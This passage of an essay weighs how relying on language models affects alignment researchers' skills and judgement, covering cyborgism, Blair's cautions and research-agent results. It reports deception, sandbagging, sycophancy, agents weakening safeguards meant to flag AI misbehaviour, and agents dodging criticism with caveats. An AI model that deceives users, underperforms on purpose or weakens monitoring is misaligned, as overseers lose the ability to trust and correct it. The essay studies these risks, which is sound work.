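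Grunewald asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph introducing AI chip smuggling, a subject he has researched, and went through it phrase by phrase to show what an author can miss. Claude accurately described the chips as compact, but smugglers usually move whole servers, which they relabel as other goods instead of hiding. Claude gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands of chips a year to perhaps more than a hundred thousand, although Grunewald thinks the low figures are almost certainly wrong. It also described the budget of the US agency that enforces the rules as "better suited to a far smaller problem" instead of stating the amount.

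Grunewald calls the paragraph "not terrible". He worries that he would have missed most of these faults if he hadn't known the subject well, whereas writing the paragraph himself would have forced him to notice where he was confused. One of the faults also appears in his own work. In 2023 he published a forecast of smuggling that was probably too low by a factor of ten, and he suspects it may be in Claude's training data.

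One commenter on Mills's post called for blind tests, arguing that people who recognise AI prose by its tics remember the bad examples and never learn that some of the good prose they took for human work was written by AI. Grunewald's exercise is open to the same objection, because he knew where the paragraph came from and was looking for faults. A junior analyst's paragraph might not have fared much better under the same scrutiny.

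Blind tests could settle whether AI prose is worse for readers, but they wouldn't show what the author loses by not writing. Another commenter wanted to keep these questions apart and compared writing to physical exercise, which is good for people but doesn't oblige them to take jobs loading lorries. Writing without AI may likewise become a "mental gym". Contractor and Reyes offer some evidence about the effect on authors. Students in their study who had AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, yet they learned more. That counts against any claim that people learn only by writing, though learning how CRISPR works is different from finding out whether one's own argument is coherent.

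*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply to Mills written jointly with Claude, argues that thinking and writing sentences are separable, and that for someone with a full-time job, the alternative to an AI-written article is often no article. It also concedes that a model can develop a user's thesis into a coherent picture that has drifted towards what the user would like to be true. Stafiniak keeps some of Claude's supporting arguments because they are interesting rather than because they are exactly what he would have written. The text also says that a friend raised a challenge after reading a draft, but Stafiniak inserted a note saying that the friend had never seen the draft. Writing this way may be acceptable in exploratory philosophy, but in a research report it would mean publishing reasons that nobody had checked.

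Grunewald allows AI for brainstorming and analysis, but he isn't sure this is consistent with the rest of his position, since both also involve effortful thinking. He thinks it's probably fine as long as people then test their beliefs by writing them down. Writing helps people judge ideas, because it may expose weak ones, but it does less for the skill of coming up with ideas, which people practise while brainstorming. The EA Forum contributor who wants models kept out of brainstorming is more consistent on this point.

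### From coding and puzzles to research

Shen and Tamkin's result applies fairly directly to the programming that much alignment research involves. A newcomer who has a model write all the code while learning an interpretability library will probably be worse at finding a bug that makes a result look exciting. Nanda's rule against copying and pasting a model's code in tutorials is a good guard against this risk.

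There is much less evidence about how reliance affects choosing problems and judging arguments. *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy*, a LessWrong post, argues that the skills most at risk include framing the right question and sensing where a plausible answer will fail. It offers examples but no data. A commenter replied that using AI is good practice at spotting failures, because models make so many errors. The author expected this practice to dwindle as models improve. The faults in Claude Fable 5's paragraph on smuggling suggest that spotting some of the remaining errors already takes an expert.

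Sessions in the trials with engineers, students and online participants also lasted little more than an hour, the longest follow-up was a week, and most of the tasks had right answers. Liu and colleagues showed people the solution whenever they got a problem wrong, and Wu and colleagues showed it after every puzzle. A researcher who picks a project may wait a year to find out whether it was a good choice, and may never find out. She makes few such choices, so each one she hands to a model could take away a large part of her practice. But if a model helps her finish three projects in the time one would have taken, she has three outcomes to learn from. Nobody has run a trial that compares these effects on research taste, the judgement of which questions and approaches are promising.

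A researcher may also learn more from a project's outcome if she writes down her own choice and her reasons before asking a language model. She can then go back and see where her judgement was wrong. If she lets the model choose and the project fails, she learns that the project was a bad idea, but not whether she would have chosen it herself.

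## Keeping human judgement when models share or do the research

A researcher can write down her own choice before asking a model only if the two work in separate turns. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and janus proposed that a person and a language model instead develop a line of thought together, a sentence or a paragraph at a time, with the person deciding where it goes.

### Working with a model that only continues text

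Kees and janus wanted to use base models, which are trained only to predict text. A chatbot is a base model with further training in answering questions and behaving acceptably. A base model given half a letter continues it, and on a second try may continue it in a completely different direction. It also drifts off topic, invents facts and doesn't work towards any goal.

At the time, OpenAI planned to hand much of alignment research to automated assistants, with humans mostly overseeing them. Kees and janus thought this was dangerous because turning a base model into a good assistant means fixing its weaknesses, and a model that reliably pursues goals over long periods is closer to one that could take control from people. They expected assistants to become really useful only shortly before models that could take control appeared, leaving little time to benefit from the assistants. They also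 thought the extra training narrowed what a model could produce.

Their alternative was to leave the model as it is and have the person make up for what it lacks. The person supplies the goal, remembers what the project is about and notices when the text no longer matches reality. The model can draw on some knowledge of nearly every subject and start afresh from any premise, whereas someone who has spent weeks on a problem tends to keep thinking about it the same way. The model's unpredictability is also useful, because a researcher who needs one good idea can throw away the bad ones, even though a company can't easily sell a chatbot that is occasionally brilliant and often wrong.

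Janus had worked like this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and had built a tool called Loom that displays text as a branching tree. Janus would generate several continuations of a passage, usually fewer than five but sometimes a hundred or more, choose one, and branch again within a paragraph or so. They wrote little by hand, often just a word or half a sentence. To explore an idea about alignment, they might put it in a story or an invented comment thread and see how the model developed it. Their largest tree was about 10,000 pages long.

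The direct benefit to alignment research was modest. Janus thought GPT-3 was too weak to help much, although a running joke was that GPT-3 had already suggested any idea a collaborator had. Janus put more value on what they had learned about how language models behave. Kees and janus admitted that much of the evidence for their approach was anecdotal.

### Whether only the human steers

Cyborgism relies on the claim that only the human steers. One commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Another agreed that human steering was important to the idea but said the claim was false when stated unconditionally, because some of the steering happens inside the model's continuations.

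Janus's account of Loom's origin supports the doubters. Janus wanted a better way to handle branching text. In a GPT-3 story they were steering, a character mentioned a "Loom Space", so janus had another character ask about it. In one branch, the model then wrote an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described the interface janus had been trying to imagine. Janus had selected every step but had not anticipated the manual. They could reject any text, but they were mostly choosing among things GPT-3 had written. Someone picking from a chatbot's five suggested experiments is in a similar position, with fewer options.

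A commenter who had worked in a similar way described reaching a point where there was no barrier between their thoughts and the generated text. Janus had experienced this too, and had designed interfaces to encourage it. Seeing many continuations side by side gave janus some distance, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. Even so, a person working this way would struggle to say afterwards which ideas had been their own.

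Attempting a question first and cyborgism both leave the goal and the final judgement to the person, but they conflict over timing and practice. A cyborg wants surprising text from the model while her own thoughts are still unformed, which is when she is most easily anchored. She could write a paragraph about the question and what a good answer would look like before opening Loom. The conflict over practice is harder to resolve. Kees and janus wanted alignment researchers to become skilled at steering models, which takes many hours of use, while people who worry about deskilling want researchers to spend some of those hours working without a model.

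### Collaborators for alignment theory

Abram Demski, in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), also preferred collaboration to autonomy, though he mostly used chatbots. He thought companies favoured models that take a request and deliver a result because they are easier to train, easier to imagine and more appealing to people who control budgets. When his brother told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, it listed generic advice. His brother had a specific idea that he hadn't finished explaining, and a collaborator would have asked about it.

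Demski found models useful for programming, because he could keep pointing out faults until the code worked. In his own field, mathematical and philosophical alignment theory, he got "garbage". He was mostly using versions of Claude older than Claude 3, which agreed with whatever he said, and any reasoning they gave was usually bad. He therefore feared that models would speed up work on making AI more capable more than they would speed up safety research.

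Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. The researchers would need their own approach to alignment, because if everyone only plans to use AI to speed up alignment research, there is no independent research for the AI to speed up. In effect, he was asking the field to attempt the problem first, as Raemon and others ask individuals to do.

Demski's verdict on the models is now out of date, at least for the formal part of the work. As of the end of 2026, models can prove research-level theorems, including some that had been open for decades, so a theorist with a precise conjecture can expect real help. But Demski's work also involves translating ideas from ordinary language into formal definitions, which is harder to check because software can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "corrigible" (roughly, willing to accept correction)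 but not that the definition captures what people meant by the word.

### A model inside one's own reasoning

A model good enough to collaborate with can also mislead more convincingly. In *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* (2025), Alice Blair warns that this threatens even capable, strong-willed people, who see how much more they could do with a model as an external brain. She compares the danger to agreeing with a friend on the conclusion of a complicated argument, then realising at home that one step was subtly wrong and that any other step you skimmed could be wrong too.

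To test whether a model could do this on purpose, Blair asked o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, for deceptive arguments about machine learning, the field she knows best. After some back-and-forth, it gave her arguments whose flaw she couldn't find, even though she knew there was one and had a hint about which step contained it. These arguments were in a highly theoretical area that she wasn't very familiar with. The model failed to fool her in areas she knew very well.

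This was one person's informal test, and the model was deceptive because she had asked it to be. Blair thought models at the time were unlikely to be secretly deceiving their users. But she could catch errors reliably only in her own specialism, and an accidental error in the neighbouring area might have been as hard to find as a deliberate one. She also worried that a model could steer someone's attention without arguing anything false, by talking more about some parts of a project or deliberately doing poor work on others so that they seemed hopeless.

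Blair suggests several safeguards and gives a weakness for each. One, similar to attempting a question first, is to predict before a conversation how it might change your mind, and to re-examine your reasoning if you reach a view you didn't predict. She concedes that a model could still push you towards a view you had predicted, and that the method fails completely against a sufficiently capable model. She also advises more suspicion of advice that is hard to reverse, such as buying a house, than of advice to go for a walk, though this can make people too passive when the best course is irreversible. Consulting several models from different developers helps only if they wouldn't all mislead in the same way, and you may just end up believing the most persuasive wrong argument.

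One commenter noticed that all the practical suggestions still involved using models, and added the option of never talking to them. The commenter didn't argue for it, but wanted people deciding how much to use models to remember that they could choose not to use them at all. Blair replied that anyone that cautious should also avoid people who talk to models. She was betting that, for now, the extra safety research she could do was worth the risk. Another reader asked why anyone would leave that decision to Blair, since stronger models might already have influenced her. A later update in the thread described Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model that seemed able to deceive its user in some domains.

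A model can mislead someone badly without any deception. A researcher wrote on LessWrong that they had relied on LLMs more heavily than ever before for a project in early 2025. After reading more about parts of the subject without a model, they concluded that the project had left them with "a very misleading big picture" and stopped using models for that kind of open-ended learning. Another participant, who uses LLMs for almost everything substantial they write, defended the practice, saying that models may invent details but not the high-level picture of a field, and that newer models were much more truthful than those of six months earlier.

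Better models may well have reduced this problem, but the researcher's complaint was about the high-level picture, which the defender considered safe. The complaint also exposes a gap in the second-opinion habit, which exempts primers on unfamiliar subjects. Someone new to a subject can't produce an answer worth comparing with the model's, so trying first gives them little protection. A third participant suggested learning the basics from models, then reading richer expert sources before reporting any conclusions.

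### If models will soon do most of the research

All these precautions take time. One commenter on *Cyborgism* argued in 2023 that a person who must take part in every step becomes the bottleneck. The commenter expected agents to speed up research more than cyborgism, and would have been very surprised if cyborgism raised the rate of research by even 50%. If models will soon do most research, someone who spends this year maintaining her unaided skills is preparing for work that is about to disappear, when alignment research may be especially urgent.

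Agents are improving fast. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed without human help 46% of October's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from changes in the tasks its researchers give to agents. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

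In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, that the company's progress was probably already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Even on his estimate, it would be a mistake to plan a career on the assumption that models will stay as they are.

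The completion rates cover tasks that a researcher had already chosen to hand over. OpenAI's September report says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. The Decoder reports a bolder claim from Anthropic, that humans there make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But an agent may make hundreds of small directional decisions while carrying out one made by a person, so this percentage is weak evidence of who makes the important ones.

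Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that nobody had broken into tasks for them. They gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

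The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

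Agents do better when they have a score to measure their progress. Kirgis and colleagues mention several scored tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as optimising the training of small language models. But when the AI company Prime Intellect gave several models a training task of this kind without internet access, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The ingredients that worked best all resembled ones already in the literature.

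These results show that the OpenAI percentages don't measure the share of research that models can do, but not that the gap will last. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and their reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. They plan to test more papers with other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and models' judgement could improve as quickly.

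The objection matters more the longer the practice takes. Someone who expects agents to write nearly all research code by 2028 could reasonably decline to spend a week writing code by hand, except while learning. But writing down which of three projects looks best, and why, takes fifteen minutes. Even a researcher who expects to hand over most of her work within two years has time for that, and until then she still has to choose what the agents work on.

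### Supervising work one no longer does

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, survey respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Using Claude well requires supervising it, and some worried that heavy use may erode the coding skills needed to do so, a problem the company calls the paradox of supervision. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely for tasks than about being unable to do them alone. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way" and thought it took experience to see the problem.

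Some employees occasionally did a task by hand that they knew Claude could handle, to keep themselves sharp, but others saw no need. One said their engineering skills were definitely atrophying but could come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was before Claude, which they did not expect. This is a fair reply to someone who practises in case the tool disappears, but it doesn't address the worry about supervision, which applies only while people keep using the tool.

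The survey shows what staff feared, but not how much skill they had lost. The answers weren't anonymous, people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply, and the models were much weaker than today's. Models may also take over some of the supervision. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the automated reviewers raised many of the faults human experts later found, and never accepted a paper. But the agents failed to act on the criticism, and a person would have had to tell them to start again.

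Alignment researchers have a particular reason to stay able to supervise a model's work, because the model doing the research may be of the same kind as the model under study. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A researcher who can't follow an experiment on such agents without another agent's help can't independently check whether the result is reassuring.

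Anthropic's staff mostly delegated work that was easy to verify, unimportant or boring, and kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depend on taste for themselves. Many said this boundary kept shifting. Between February and August 2025, the share of the company's Claude Code use that went to designing or planning code rose from 1% to about 10%. The increase may mean Claude had become better at design, or only that teams had become more willing to ask it for help.

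How easily a researcher can check an agent's work is a better guide to what to delegate than the agent's success rate. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Bad code will often fail a test, and the researcher can then have the agent try again or write it herself. If an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, she may not find out until the run has finished. A model's judgement about whether an experiment measures the right thing, or whether a negative result should end a project, is even harder to check, because she has to think through most of the question to know whether the model is right. Writing down her own answer first therefore takes the least extra effort on these tasks.

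The effort needed to check a task can depend on who is checking it. Blair could find the flaws in her own specialism but not in the neighbouring area. An experienced interpretability researcher may see in a minute that a plot is too good to be true, while a newcomer would have to redo the experiment to find out.
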